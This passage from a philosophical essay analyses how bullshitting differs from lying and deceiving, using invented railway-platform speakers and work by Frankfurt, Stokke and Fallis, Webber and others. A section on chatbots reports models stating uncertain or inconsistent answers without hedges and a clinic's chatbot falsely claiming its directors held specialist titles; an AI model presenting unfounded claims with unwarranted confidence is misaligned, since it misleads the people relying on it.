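Sometimes a speaker notices the false impression only after creating it. The traveller thanks Cal, walks past the departures board without looking at it and sits down. Cal realises that the man has taken him seriously, and says nothing.

Silence can amount to a statement. Mahon cites *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case in which a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. But prospective jurors know that the court will treat an unraised hand as a "no", and speakers on a platform have not agreed that their silence means they were serious about what they said.

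Lackey has proposed a wider notion of being deceptive, which includes concealing information by hiding it or keeping it secret. This would cover Cal if he kept quiet so that the traveller would not discover what he had done, perhaps because he was embarrassed. It would not naturally cover him if he kept quiet because he couldn't be bothered to get up, since we don't usually say that a lazy man is keeping a secret. In that case, Cal failed to correct a mistake that he ought to have corrected, and could have in three seconds, which may be as bad as deceiving the traveller without being deception.

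#### When it never crosses his mind

Cal, as first described, does none of this, and he doesn't think about it afterwards either. According to the argument, he knows the traveller will believe him. He does know this in the sense that he would say so if asked, but people often know things that don't influence what they are doing.

Suppose a man knows that the baby next door sleeps at two o'clock, but isn't thinking of it when he starts his lawnmower at two and wakes the baby. He could have worked out what the noise would do, but he did not wake the baby intentionally, or even consent to waking it. The argument about Cal makes it easy to confuse having an effect in mind with knowing enough to predict it. It is plausible that someone deceives if he speaks with the likely effect on his hearer in mind. Cal knows enough to predict the effect, but he does not have it in mind when he speaks, so the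 argument does not show that he deceives.

One could reply that people do many things intentionally without thinking about them. An experienced driver means to change gear even when she does it while talking to her passenger. An experienced speaker may likewise adopt a knowledgeable tone intentionally but without thinking about it. Cal might then count as a deceptive insinuator in Reitsma's sense after all.

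Such intentions are possible, but we can tell them apart from mere habits by what someone does when something goes wrong. If the gear slips, the driver tries again, because changing gear was part of getting home. If the traveller said "You don't sound very sure", Ben would repair the impression by mentioning that he took the train last week. Cal would shrug and say that he wasn't sure. He speaks in a plain voice out of habit and would do nothing to protect the belief it produces. A speaker who did protect that belief, even without reflecting, would show that he had been relying on it all along.

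Harris reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He argues that a person cannot try to hide something he is unaware of, so unintentional indifference cannot be a way of deceiving. Harris still wants to count it as bullshit, and explains what is wrong with it as negligence. A roofer who throws rubble into a busy street without looking is negligent whether she is lazy, ignorant or malicious, because a reasonable person would have looked. Likewise, a speaker may be negligent in saying something without caring whether it is true, whatever state of mind led him to do so.

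One of Harris's examples is almost the same as Cal's case, but with more at stake. A man is serving food at a departmental party when someone asks whether a dish contains peanut oil. He doesn't know that people can be allergic to peanuts, takes the question for small talk, and says "no" without knowing or caring whether this is true. The dish does contain peanut oil, and the person who asked ends up in hospital. The man has done something seriously wrong, but it would be strange to accuse him of deceit, because he didn't think his answer mattered to anybody.

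Heffer would not call the man negligent, because Heffer thinks that only people with particular roles, such as doctors or journalists, have a specific duty to take care in what they say. Harris prefers Jennifer Saul's account, which also considers the likely consequences of speaking and the speaker's ability to avoid harming others. By that standard Cal is somewhat negligent. He has no official role and missing a stop is only a nuisance, but he could have avoided the risk without any trouble. Harris adds that someone who is negligent on purpose is doubly blameworthy, which may explain why Ben seems worse than Cal even if they are equally careless of the traveller's plans.

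Harris's worry about requiring awareness concerns a different sort of speaker. Frankfurt warns that habitual bullshitters may stop attending to the facts. Harris infers that they will eventually be unable to tell whether they care about the truth, and so unable to hide that they don't. On Frankfurt's account, they would then no longer be bullshitters. Harris compares this to excusing drunk drivers because they have been heavy drinkers for years.

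The inference is too quick. A man who has stopped checking timetables may know that he has stopped, even if he no longer knows when the trains run. Most practised bullshitters probably still know this much about themselves, and go on deceiving people while knowing it. If someone has lost this knowledge, the comparison with drunk drivers is a reason to blame him for getting into that condition and for the harm he does in it, but not a reason to say that he intends a deception he no longer notices.

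### Speakers who believe themselves earnest

Cal never considers whether he is being earnest. Other speakers firmly believe that they are trying to say what is true when they are not.

Kotzee asks how people can "believe their own bullshit", as we often say they do. If bullshit involves deception, they would have to deceive themselves, which looks impossible because a deceiver has to know something his victim does not. Kotzee solves the problem by spreading the process over time. A man who has waited on the same platform every morning for years might enjoy telling passengers about the trains. At first he makes his answers up. Because people thank him, he keeps repeating them, gradually stops thinking about them, and eventually forgets that he invented them. He is then like an honest person repeating what someone else told him, although he was the original source.

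Kotzee holds that what this man believes is still bullshit, because it was bullshit when he first said it. But it doesn't follow that he is still deceiving anyone. A passenger who asks him about Ely this morning rightly thinks that he believes his answer and wants to be helpful. Both the passenger and the man are wrong about his grounds for that answer. He deceived the passengers he met years ago, and as a result he is now unintentionally misleading this one.

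The change does not make him less dangerous. Harris calls people who pass on bullshit in good faith "asymptomatic", because they show no awkward motive or nervousness that might put a hearer on guard. Friends and relatives can spread bullshit in this way because people already trust them, while a salesman has to win trust from strangers.

Kotzee also gives a real example of a speaker whose earnestness could mean several things. During power cuts in South Africa's Western Cape, the minister responsible, Alec Erwin, suggested that a bolt found in a turbine at the Koeberg power station had been put there as sabotage. If he knew that it hadn't, he was lying. If he didn't care whether it had, and wanted people to think that the electricity company had the situation under control, he was bullshitting. Or he may have been desperate for an explanation and really believed it, in which case Kotzee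 would call him gullible. Erwin later denied having said "sabotage" and spoke of "human instrumentality". Kotzee thinks most people would call that bullshit, although it was true, since a bolt cannot get into a turbine on its own.

A man who believes in sabotage because it would be convenient may be more than gullible. He may avoid asking the engineers, the one enquiry that might change his mind, because he half suspects what they would say. If he then tells the public what he believes, he is not simply honest, since trying to say what is true usually involves some effort, such as checking when checking is easy. Whether he deceives his audience depends on how much he suspects. If he is aware enough of his doubt to avoid testing it, he knows that he is offering more assurance than he has, and he is relying on people not to find out. If he has suppressed the doubt completely, he is closer to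 the man who answers questions every morning.

Self-deception of this kind seems to be a matter of degree, unlike textbook cases of lying, and this makes accusations risky. Kotzee thinks that calling someone a bullshitter accuses him of dishonesty, and that we should reserve the word for cases where we can prove the dishonesty from what he knew or from his contradicting himself. He applies this to academics who announce, with "absolute earnestness and preachy air", that there is no such thing as truth. G. A. Cohen took their apparent honesty to show that bullshit need not be dishonest. Kotzee prefers to say that we cannot call them bullshitters until we have evidence that they did not mean it.

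But Frankfurt's essay ends with earnest people, who have given up on getting the facts right and try instead to be true to themselves. Frankfurt thinks this is hopeless, because nothing suggests that the truth about oneself is the easiest to know, and he concludes that "sincerity itself is bullshit". Harris observes that such a person may be honestly trying to describe herself. If she is bullshitting, it cannot be because she is deliberately indifferent to the truth, and she isn't hiding anything either. Frankfurt could say that she fails at sincerity without being a bullshitter, but then he would have to give up his conclusion. If he keeps it, at least one kind of bullshit involves no attempt to deceive.

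### A machine that sounds sure

Chatbots are an extreme case of seeming earnest without planning to. In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it was built to continue text in a likely way rather than to say what is true. They argued more tentatively that it may also produce hard bullshit, because its function is to seem like a speaker who means what he says, and that function might count as an intention to mislead people about what it is doing.

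That description belongs to an early stage of the technology. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of how the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, but in November, given the same prompt, it replied that there was no record of any such incident. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan answered Hicks, Humphries and Slater in the same journal in 2025. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, they argue that models tuned by developers for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Gunkel and Coghlan would judge whether an output is bullshit by its flaws, not by the process behind it. Routledge's *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) also rejects the 2024 argument and proposes a different account of the models' function.

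A narrower complaint, that models can fail to show how uncertain their answers are, has held up better. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) found that even strong models may give different answers when someone repeats a question, yet state each one without a hedge or with hedges that don't reflect the variation. They trained models to express this uncertainty without changing the underlying spread of answers. The fault they found is more like misrepresenting one's grounds for a claim than misrepresenting what one is trying to do.

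It is also doubtful that chatbots assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second. If so, the argument that seeming earnest amounts to deceiving does not apply to a chatbot, however earnest it sounds.

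People can still make their own assertions through a chatbot, and others can sanction them for it. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, describes a German ruling of May 2026, not yet final when he wrote, against a cosmetic surgery clinic. Its chatbot had told enquirers that the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The court ordered the clinic to stop. To tell whether anybody had deceived the enquirers, we would need to know what the people who ran the clinic intended, foresaw or never thought about.

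## Whether an indifferent speaker can also be lying

Whether or not Cal deceives him, the traveller might well call Cal a liar. In 1986 Frankfurt would have disagreed. He wrote that nobody can lie "unless he thinks he knows the truth", whereas bullshit requires no such conviction. He thought Pascal was not lying to Wittgenstein because she did not presume to know how run-over dogs feel, and so could not be deliberately saying something she presumed to be false. By the same reasoning, Cal isn't lying, because he doesn't presume to know where the train stops.

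Frankfurt's account of lying requires slightly too much. Ann need not think she knows where the train does stop, as long as she believes that it doesn't stop at Ely. A bigger difficulty is that his contrast covers only indifferent speakers who have no view about whether what they say is true, and many indifferent speakers do have one. The carpet salesman who calls the wool Welsh, without caring whether it is, may have seen a New Zealand label on the back. He would have called it Welsh anyway, so he is still indifferent. But he now believes that the wool isn't Welsh, and he wants the customer to believe that it is.

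On the traditional definition, that makes the salesman a liar. The 1986 essay is less clear about him, because Frankfurt also wrote that a lie must be grounded in a belief that it is not true. The salesman believes that "Welsh" is not true, but that belief isn't why he says it.

In his 2002 reply to Cohen, Frankfurt says that an indifferent speaker can also be lying. Advertisers who don't care what the truth is may still happen to know unwelcome facts about a product. When they convey something they know to be false, they are "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well". Stokke and Fallis agree that a person can know something without caring about it. But few liars care about falsehood for its own sake. If that makes them indifferent to truth, then most liars are also bullshitters, and Frankfurt did not identify anything distinct from ordinary lying.

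### Questions under discussion

In 2017 Stokke and Fallis tried to avoid this result by saying more exactly what a bullshitter is indifferent to. They think of conversation as a joint inquiry in which people add information to the common ground to find out how things are. A conversation usually addresses some narrower question, which they call the question under discussion. A speaker may ask it aloud, or everybody may take it for granted.

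Suppose the traveller asks Cal, "Does the next train stop at Ely?" and Cal says, "Yes, it does." The traveller then asks, "Can I get a coffee here?" and Cal, who bought one ten minutes ago at the kiosk by the ticket office, says, "There's a kiosk by the ticket office." He gives both answers in the same voice, but he is bullshitting only about the train. Under the 2017 definition, which Briciu quotes, a speaker bullshits relative to a particular question when he answers it without being concerned to give either an answer his evidence suggests is true or one it suggests is false. Whitcomb, in *Bullshit Questions*, simplifies this to trying to add something to the common ground without caring whether it is a true answer to the question.

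Dee wants the question about Ely to receive a true answer, Ann wants it to receive a false one, and Ben and Cal don't mind which. Most liars, though, are less interested in falsehood than Ann is. In an example that Stokke and Fallis discuss, Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago. She tells him that it is always raining there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. She would be just as happy if it were true, but she wants Tom to accept that particular answer. On the 2017 account, Louise therefore cares enough about how the question is answered to be lying without bullshitting.

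The account classifies the carpet salesman oddly. Before he sees the label, he has no view about where the wool comes from and doesn't care, so he counts as bullshitting. Once he has seen it, he is in Louise's position, because he wants the customer to accept a particular answer that he believes is false. He now counts as lying and no longer as bullshitting. Yet he says the same thing for the same reason, with the same lack of concern, and it is hard to see how reading a label could have stopped him from bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis remark in their 2025 paper that Louise is like Frankfurt's advertisers. So the 2017 account excludes people whom Frankfurt described as both lying and bullshitting.

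Briciu objects instead that the account leaves out people who sincerely spread conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, and Stokke and Fallis accept that it does. This affects what we should call bullshit, but not whether bullshitters can lie, because someone who believes what he says isn't lying.

### Four people who say what they believe is false

Stokke and Fallis returned to the problem in 2025 by comparing Louise with three other speakers. One of them, Jerry, has no plans for the evening when a friend invites him to dinner. He would rather stay home and watch television, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. Stokke and Fallis call this an ordinary lie because Jerry wants his friend to believe a particular thing that he knows is false.

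In the next case, a stranger asks some children for directions to the library, and they send him two blocks the wrong way just for fun. Augustine, who divided lies into eight types, would have called this a "real lie". In the other seven types, the speaker wants something else and lies only because he thinks he has to. Augustine thought that such people lie unwillingly and are not liars in the strictest sense. Frankfurt used this distinction to explain what is peculiar about bullshitters. Most people treat a statement's falsity as at least a weak reason not to make it. Augustine's real liar treats it as a reason to make the statement, and the bullshitter treats it as no reason either way. The children want the stranger to be wrong, so they cannot be indifferent to whether what they tell him is true.

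The last speaker is the patriotic orator with the cherry-tree story. In this version she has researched Washington's life and firmly believes the story is false. Stokke and Fallis think it fairly uncontroversial that she is both lying and bullshitting. But they define lying as asserting something one believes is false, whether or not one wants anyone to believe it. On the traditional definition she isn't lying, because she doesn't care whether her audience believes the story. For the same reason, Frankfurt held that his own Fourth of July orator wasn't lying.

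Louise is therefore a better test of whether someone can do both, because she does want Tom to believe her. Stokke and Fallis consider three ways of classifying her and Jerry.

One response is to say that both Louise and Jerry are bullshitting, as Fallis concluded in an earlier paper. Neither says something false *because* it is false. Louise wants money, and Jerry wants to get out of dinner without upsetting his friend. If we feel that only Louise is bullshitting, perhaps we are being kinder to Jerry because his motive is nicer. On this view, Frankfurt noticed an aspect of everyday lying that can also occur without a lie. But this understanding of indifference is too broad. Jerry may not have enjoyed saying something false, but he was certainly paying attention to the facts. He had to invent an engagement only because he knew he didn't have one.

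The 2017 account implies another possibility, that neither is bullshitting. Zubia Landa's view that liars, unlike bullshitters, have to take responsibility for what they say seems to support this. Tom won't buy the umbrella unless Louise seems willing to take responsibility for what she says about the weather.

The remaining possibility is that Louise is bullshitting as well as lying, while Jerry is only lying. This view fits Frankfurt's remark about advertisers and still doesn't count most lies as bullshit. To defend it, Stokke and Fallis need to find a difference between Louise and Jerry beyond how nice their motives are.

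### What the speaker would otherwise have said

Stokke and Fallis find the difference in their test of whether a speaker is guided by the truth. A speaker fails the test if he would make the same statement for the same reasons whether he believed or disbelieved it. To apply the test, we have to imagine situations close to the actual one, in which little has changed except the speaker's belief, so what Louise would say if she were a weather forecaster is irrelevant.

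If Louise had believed that it always rains in Chicago, she would still have said so to sell the umbrella. If Jerry had really been having dinner with his mother, he would have said so because it was true. He might also have been glad of the excuse, but that would not have been why he gave it. So Louise counts as a bullshitter and Jerry doesn't, though both are lying.

To support this, Stokke and Fallis consider how we might rebuke Louise and Jerry. We could tell Louise that even if she had believed what she said, she would only have been saying it to make a sale. But it would be odd to tell Jerry, on an evening when he really was seeing his mother, that he was just saying so to get out of dinner. We might complain that he would have lied if he had needed to. That would be a reason not to trust him in general, but it wouldn't make him a bullshitter.

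The test depends on details that the stories leave open. If it did always rain in Chicago, Tom would need an umbrella, and a decent saleswoman might mention the rain for his sake as well as hers. Stokke and Fallis have to assume that Louise has no such concern for him. They also acknowledge in a note that Jerry would arguably be bullshitting if his overriding aim were to avoid the dinner. He made up the story because he wanted to watch television, so avoiding the dinner could easily have been his overriding aim. Small changes to what Louise and Jerry care about could therefore reverse how the test classifies them.

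The test also needs a way of deciding how precisely to describe a speaker's reasons. Stokke and Fallis point out that people rarely say something only because it is true, since they usually also want to persuade, comfort or advise somebody. They therefore require only that a speaker's reasons differ depending on what he believes. But if we describe Jerry's reason as "to decline politely", it is the same whether or not he is seeing his mother. If we describe Louise's reasons in enough detail, they differ, because in one case she would be selling Tom something he needs.

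Ann's case is easier because she wants the traveller to be wrong. If she had believed that the train stops at Ely, she would have told him that it doesn't. Her answer depends on her belief as much as Dee's does, which makes her more like the children than like Jerry. But suppose she really wants the bench he is about to sit on, and thinks he will leave it if he believes this is his train. She would then say "Yes, it does" whatever she believed. Since she believes that the train doesn't stop, she would still be lying, but by this test she would also be bullshitting.

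Ben and Cal are harder to test, because they neither believe nor disbelieve that the train stops. We have to ask what they would have said if they had held a belief. If Ben had thought that the train ran straight through Ely, he would surely have said so instead of saying yes, since that is what a seasoned traveller would do. So the test does not show that he fails to be guided by the truth, although he is clearly a bullshitter. Cal might be the sort of person who says yes to everything. But if he is just idle, he might well give the right answer if he happened to know it, because that takes no more effort than making one up.

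This doesn't refute Stokke and Fallis. They say that a speaker who meets the test is not guided by the truth, and other speakers may fail to be guided by it in other ways. An obvious addition is to ask what a speaker says when he has no belief. Dee would say "I don't know". Ben and Cal say "Yes, it does", and they can't be guided by what they take to be true because they have no belief either way.

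| Speaker | Belief about what he or she says | Would the opposite belief have changed the statement or the reasons for it? | Lying on the traditional definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry | False | Yes, unless he cares only about avoiding dinner | Yes |
| Louise | False | No, if she cares only about the sale | Yes |
| Ann | False | Yes, she would have said the reverse | Yes |
| The cherry-tree orator | False | No | No, because she isn't trying to be believed |
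| Ben | None | He had no belief to reverse, but would probably have given a correct answer if he knew it | No |
| Cal | None | He had no belief to reverse, and might have said yes regardless | No |

### Aiming to be believed

In *Bullshit activities*, Easwaran (2023) defines lying and bullshitting so that they never overlap. On his account, honest speakers and liars both have a main aim that involves getting the hearer to believe what they say by trusting their honesty, but honest speakers believe what they say and liars believe it is false. Anyone else who makes a statement is bullshitting.

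There are two ways to bullshit. One is to speak mainly for some purpose that doesn't involve being believed, as the cherry-tree orator does. The other is to try to be believed without having any belief about whether what one says is true. Easwaran's example is a political partisan who supports his party for its health policies. He tells an undecided voter who cares about housing that the party will make homes more affordable. He wants her to believe him, but he has no idea whether it is true.

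Ben probably belongs with the partisan. He mainly wants to impress the traveller, but he can't do that unless the traveller believes his answer. Cal is bullshitting simply because he isn't trying to be believed, so this is another view on which bullshit requires no deception.

For Easwaran, Louise and Jerry are lying, not bullshitting, since both need somebody to believe something they themselves think is false. The orator is bullshitting and not lying, although she thinks her story is false. The carpet salesman still changes from a bullshitter to a liar when he reads the label, as he did on the 2017 account. Easwaran allows that lying and bullshitting may come in degrees, depending on how much being believed matters to the speaker. But this doesn't help with the salesman, because reading the label changes what he believes and not what he wants.

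Another of Easwaran's examples comes from the film *Spartacus*. A Roman general demands to know which of the captured rebels is Spartacus, and one man after another claims to be him. They don't expect the general to believe them all, but they can stop him from finding out which one is Spartacus. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such statements "knowledge-lies". Easwaran counts them as bullshit because the men aren't trying to be believed. It seems strange to call this bullshit, though, when the men care so much about whether the general learns the truth.

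Easwaran accepts that his categories don't always match how people use the words. He admits that it is inelegant to put two different kinds of speaker under one name, but he wants an account that also applies to promises, warnings and questions. Someone who clicks "Yes" on a software licence without reading it makes a promise as idle as Cal's answer, intending neither to keep to the terms nor to break them. Whitcomb describes a lawyer whose clients have lied to him so often that he no longer cares what they say. According to Whitcomb, the lawyer is bullshitting when he asks a new client whether she is innocent, but he can't be lying, because he hasn't stated anything. If they are right, indifferent speech includes many things that nobody would call lies.

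### Saying what one does not believe

Cal didn't believe his statement was false, so he didn't lie on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether or not he deceived the traveller. He also didn't intend the traveller to believe him, but the first reason is enough. Ben did want the traveller to believe him, but he didn't lie either, because he didn't believe his statement was false.

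Some philosophers would say that both men lied, because a person lies if he asserts something he doesn't believe. Stokke and Fallis attribute this view to Carson. Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False* adds Sorensen and Seana Shiffrin. The view has some appeal. The traveller relied on the answer because he thought the speaker believed it, and he was wrong about that whether he asked Ann, Ben or Cal. Suppose Cal swore in court that the train had stopped at Ely that day, without having any idea whether it had. We would not be much impressed if he protested that he had never believed the opposite.

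But we can condemn Cal's testimony without calling it a lie. He swore to tell the truth and then made no attempt to find out or remember what it was, which is a serious wrong even if his testimony didn't contradict any belief he held.

The wider definition also fails to pick out what is wrong with indifferent speakers. If Cal had half-noticed the departures board but would have said yes regardless, he would believe his answer, so he would not be lying even on the wider definition. If he had never looked up, he would be lying on that definition. Yet his answer would be equally careless in both cases, and the traveller would have no more reason to rely on it in the first case than in the second.

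The traditional definition also makes lying depend on what the speaker happens to believe, so the salesman is a liar if he has read the label but not otherwise. This is less awkward if we don't expect the word "lie" to cover everything wrong with what he says. A salesman who has read the label is misleading his customer about something he could have told her correctly, and he was already careless about the truth before he read it.

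The narrower definition also preserves a distinction people make when they complain. If the traveller is carried past Ely and later finds out what everyone on the platform was thinking, he can complain that Ann thought the train didn't stop there, but only that Cal had no idea whether it did.

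## How the cases should be classified and what the choice explains

The traveller has different complaints against Ann and Cal, and a classification that grouped the two speakers together would hide that difference. Cal also differs from Ben and from a man sounding off among friends. Philosophers have sorted such speakers in roughly three ways.

Some treat bullshitting as a kind of deception, alongside lying. They usually hold that liars deceive people about the facts, while bullshitters deceive people about what the bullshitters themselves are doing. Frankfurt suggests this in his remarks about the bullshitter's enterprise, and Webber also counts bullshit as deception. Reitsma agrees, but distinguishes bullshitters from liars by whether they insinuate the falsehood or state it.

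Others count all indifferent speech as bullshit, and call it hard if the speaker means to mislead people about his agenda and soft otherwise.

Another option is to record three facts about each speaker instead of assigning him to a single category: whether he is indifferent to truth, whether he intends to deceive, and whether he believes that what he says is false. Stokke and Fallis do part of this in a table that marks speakers as bullshitting, lying or both. The table below adds deception and lists the three facts alongside the verdicts that the other two classifications would give.

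| Speaker | Indifferent to truth? | Intends to deceive? | Believes it false? | If bullshit is a kind of deception | If bullshit can be hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | No | No | No | Neither liar nor bullshitter | Not bullshit |
| Ann | No | Yes | Yes | Liar | Not bullshit |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | Bullshitter | Hard bullshit |
| Cal | Yes | No | No | Neither liar nor bullshitter | Soft bullshit |
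| A man in a bull session | Yes | No | No | Neither liar nor bullshitter | Soft bullshit |
| Boris Johnson on his model buses | Yes | No | Probably | Neither liar nor bullshitter | Soft bullshit |

The man in the bull session is the one who tells his friends that marriage is a mistake. Boris Johnson is the bald-faced bullshitter, if Kenyon and Saul are right about him.

Treating bullshit as a kind of deception works well for Ann, Ben and the bull session. But it classes Cal with Dee, as someone who neither lies nor bullshits, although his answer is nothing like hers. It classes Boris Johnson the same way. Cal did not intend to deceive the traveller, which counts against any defender of this classification who insists that he must be doing so.

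Dividing bullshit into hard and soft makes Cal a soft bullshitter and keeps him close to Ben, which seems right. The problem is that it puts the man in the bull session in the same category as Cal. Requiring bullshitters to assert something would exclude that man, since his friends know he isn't offering his opinion for them to rely on. But it would still include Boris Johnson, who made a statement about himself in an interview. Johnson and Cal both count as soft bullshitters, even though hardly anyone believed Johnson and the traveller believed Cal.

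Recording separately whether a speaker is indifferent, intends to deceive, and believes that what they say is false avoids forcing anyone into the wrong category. It also explains why philosophers have found it so hard to agree on a single category, because the speakers already discussed cover all eight combinations. Dee has none of the three features, and Cal is only indifferent. Mary, who hid her evening with Valentino behind a true remark, only intends to deceive. The student who told the dean "I did not cheat" only believes that what she says is false, if we suppose that she would have said it for a better reason had she been innocent. Ben is indifferent and intends to deceive, Ann intends to deceive and believes that what she says is false, and Boris Johnson was indifferent and probably believed that what he said was false. The carpet salesman who has read the label has all three features.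 He was bullshitting before he read it, and now he can be lying while still bullshitting.

Even so, the three facts do not distinguish Cal from the man in the bull session. Their rows in the table are the same because the difference between them is in what their hearers believe. The friends know what sort of conversation they are having, whereas the traveller thinks Cal is telling him about the train. A table of speakers' states of mind will always omit this difference, which matters a good deal to whether anyone is harmed.

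### The greater enemy of the truth

If one of these features explained why bullshit is harmful, that would be a reason to define bullshit by it. Frankfurt thought that indifference did. He writes that a liar and an honest person are "playing on opposite sides, so to speak, in the same game". Both pay attention to the facts, the liar to hide them and the honest person to report them, so a habit of lying does not make somebody bad at telling the truth. A bullshitter pays attention only to what it suits him to say, and he may lose the habit of noticing how things are. Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

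Frankfurt argues that a person who no longer believes anybody can tell true statements from false ones has two choices. One is to stop making statements about the facts altogether, which means giving up both lying and telling the truth. The other is to keep making them, in which case they can only be bullshit.

Reitsma is surprised that this argument is mainly about what bullshitting does to the bullshitter. As he puts it, the worry is that habitual bullshitting makes a person stupider, which sounds more like imprudence than wrongdoing. He allows that a person with many false beliefs is likely to harm others too. But he doubts that the argument applies to most bullshitters, because anyone who wants to bullshit successfully has a reason to keep track of at least some of the facts. Ed and Winnie know the facts about their diet pill, and even Edwina knows her viewers.

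He also doubts that we can compare the harm done by bullshit and lies, because the same people usually produce both. When people waste their money on the diet pill, we often can't tell whether the lies or the insinuations were responsible.

Reitsma thinks Frankfurt is right about a few people and some parts of internet culture. He also grants that bullshit is worse than lying in one respect. Other people need more time to expose something that a speaker only insinuated, and a politician can exploit this by producing more bullshit than anyone can deal with.

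These objections work well against the general claim that bullshit ruins people's grip on reality. They are weaker in Cal's case, because he wants nothing from the traveller and so has no audience to study. But he probably takes care to find out where his own train stops, and one idle answer about Ely doesn't show that he is losing touch with reality.

Defenders of soft bullshit are right that the danger Frankfurt describes doesn't depend on deception, since idle talk shows the same disrespect for the truth. But the traveller's problem has little to do with how bullshitting affects Cal's character. He needs to get to Ely, and he has trusted an answer that was less reliable than he thought.

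### What a "yes" is worth

Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose the traveller might ask about any of 200 trains, 100 of which stop at Ely, so he begins with even odds. Dee is right about 90% of the trains of each kind, so she says yes to 90 of the trains that stop and, by mistake, to 10 of those that don't. Ann knows as much as Dee but always says the opposite of what she believes. Cal says yes every time.

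| Speaker | "Yes" to the 100 trains that stop | "Yes" to the 100 trains that don't | Chance that a "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Ann | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Cal | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If the traveller starts out thinking the train is as likely to stop as not, the chance that a "yes" is true is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is how often the speaker says yes when the train stops and *b* is how often the speaker says yes when it doesn't. A "yes" from someone he knows to be like Dee therefore raises the probability from 50% to 90%, and a "yes" from someone he knows to be like Ann lowers it to 10%. A "yes" from someone he knows to be like Cal leaves it at 50%, because *a* and *b* are equal for such a speaker.

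This gives Frankfurt some support. A traveller who knows that Ann is lying can still learn from her by believing the opposite, but he can learn nothing from Cal. However, this is true of Ann only because she always wants the traveller to be wrong. Louise wanted to sell Tom an umbrella, and would have told him that it always rains in Chicago whether or not she believed it. If Tom knew this, he would learn nothing from her either, although she was lying. An answer that the speaker would have given regardless of his beliefs is worthless, even if he believes it is false.

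Usually, though, the traveller doesn't know what kind of person he has asked. If he takes Cal for Dee, he becomes 90% sure that the train stops, when he has reason to be only 50% sure. His mistake about Cal causes this overconfidence, because Cal's answer would not have made him any surer if he had known how Cal came to give it. The error is the same size whether or not Cal intended the mistake. Ben did intend such a mistake, but if he also says yes to every train he knows nothing about, he leaves the traveller equally overconfident.

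If the traveller mistakes Ann for Dee, he is 90% sure of something that has only a 10% chance of being true. His confidence is too high by 80 percentage points, compared with 40 when he believes Cal. So lies can be more informative than bullshit when people recognize them as lies, but a well-informed liar does more damage when people don't. Frankfurt compares how liars and bullshitters treat the truth, and says little about which of them leaves hearers with less accurate beliefs.

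An intention to deceive can still make the damage last longer. If the traveller began to doubt what he'd been told, Ben would try to reassure him, but Cal wouldn't, and the traveller would go and check the board.

Kenyon and Saul describe a real case with much more at stake. At a COVID-19 briefing in April 2020, Donald Trump wondered aloud whether doctors could treat patients by bringing light inside the body or injecting a disinfectant. Kenyon and Saul think he was encouraging people to see him as having unusual insight into medicine. But they add that even if he was only brainstorming, it was an enormous mistake for somebody with no training to do it in public from a position of authority. Some people do seem to have followed his suggestions. Among friends who knew that he was no doctor and was only thinking aloud, the same remarks would have been ordinary bull-session talk. Whether or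 not he was trying to deceive anyone, they were dangerous because a president was speaking to people who might take him seriously.

Speakers like Cal also make honest people's answers less useful. Suppose that a quarter of the people on the platform are like Cal, the rest are like Dee, and the traveller knows these proportions but can't tell them apart. He should then be only 74% sure that a "yes" is true. If the quarter are like Ann instead, he should be 70% sure. Ann would also make a "no" less reliable, whereas Cal never says "no". *Bullshit Advertising* (2010) describes this wider harm by quoting John Stuart Mill's warning that even unintentional departures from truth weaken "the trustworthiness of human assertion". It considers bullshit less bad than lying because a bullshitter's information is less likely to be false, but also more insidious because people find it harder to recognise.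 These numbers fit the first claim, but they don't measure how good people are at catching liars, which the second claim depends on.

### Trusting liars, misleaders and bullshitters

Webber has a different reason for rejecting Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying is. He compares what happens to people's credibility when others find out what they have done. We rely on speakers both for what they state and for what they convey without stating, and he argues that we can't trust the second if we can't trust the first. To work out what someone is conveying without stating it, we have to assume that he is cooperating with us, and a cooperative speaker doesn't normally state things he doesn't believe.

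Trust in what a speaker asserts does not depend in the same way on trust in what she implies. If John finds out that Mary misled him about Valentino, he can no longer trust what she implies, but he can still ask her a direct question. Webber suggests that the boy who cried wolf would have done better to amuse himself by only hinting at wolves. When a real one arrived, he could have said so outright, and people would have had more reason to believe him.

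Webber places bullshitting between misleading and lying. He has in mind a speaker who, like Ben, states something he neither believes nor disbelieves. When we catch Ben, we can no longer assume that he states only what he believes, but we can still assume that he doesn't state what he believes to be false. When we catch Ann, we have to give up both assumptions. Webber therefore advises anyone who must depart from honesty to "mislead first, bullshit second, and lie only as a last resort."

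Webber writes that we cannot trust a liar at all. This seems to overlook what a traveller could learn from Ann by believing the opposite of what she says, but few liars are as consistent as she is, and his description fits the more ordinary sort. Someone with the same knowledge who lied about half the trains and was honest about the rest would say yes to 50 of the 100 that stop and to 50 of the 100 that don't. The traveller would learn nothing from these answers unless he could tell which were lies.

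Webber's argument applies less clearly to Cal. Webber requires a bullshitter to intend to conceal his disregard for the truth, which would exclude Cal. Yet Webber also explains that jokes and stories don't damage a speaker's credibility because he doesn't present them as informative. Cal does present his answer as informative, and if the traveller discovered how Cal came to give it, he would have the same reason to stop relying on Cal as on Ben. So the damage Webber describes doesn't depend on an intention to conceal.

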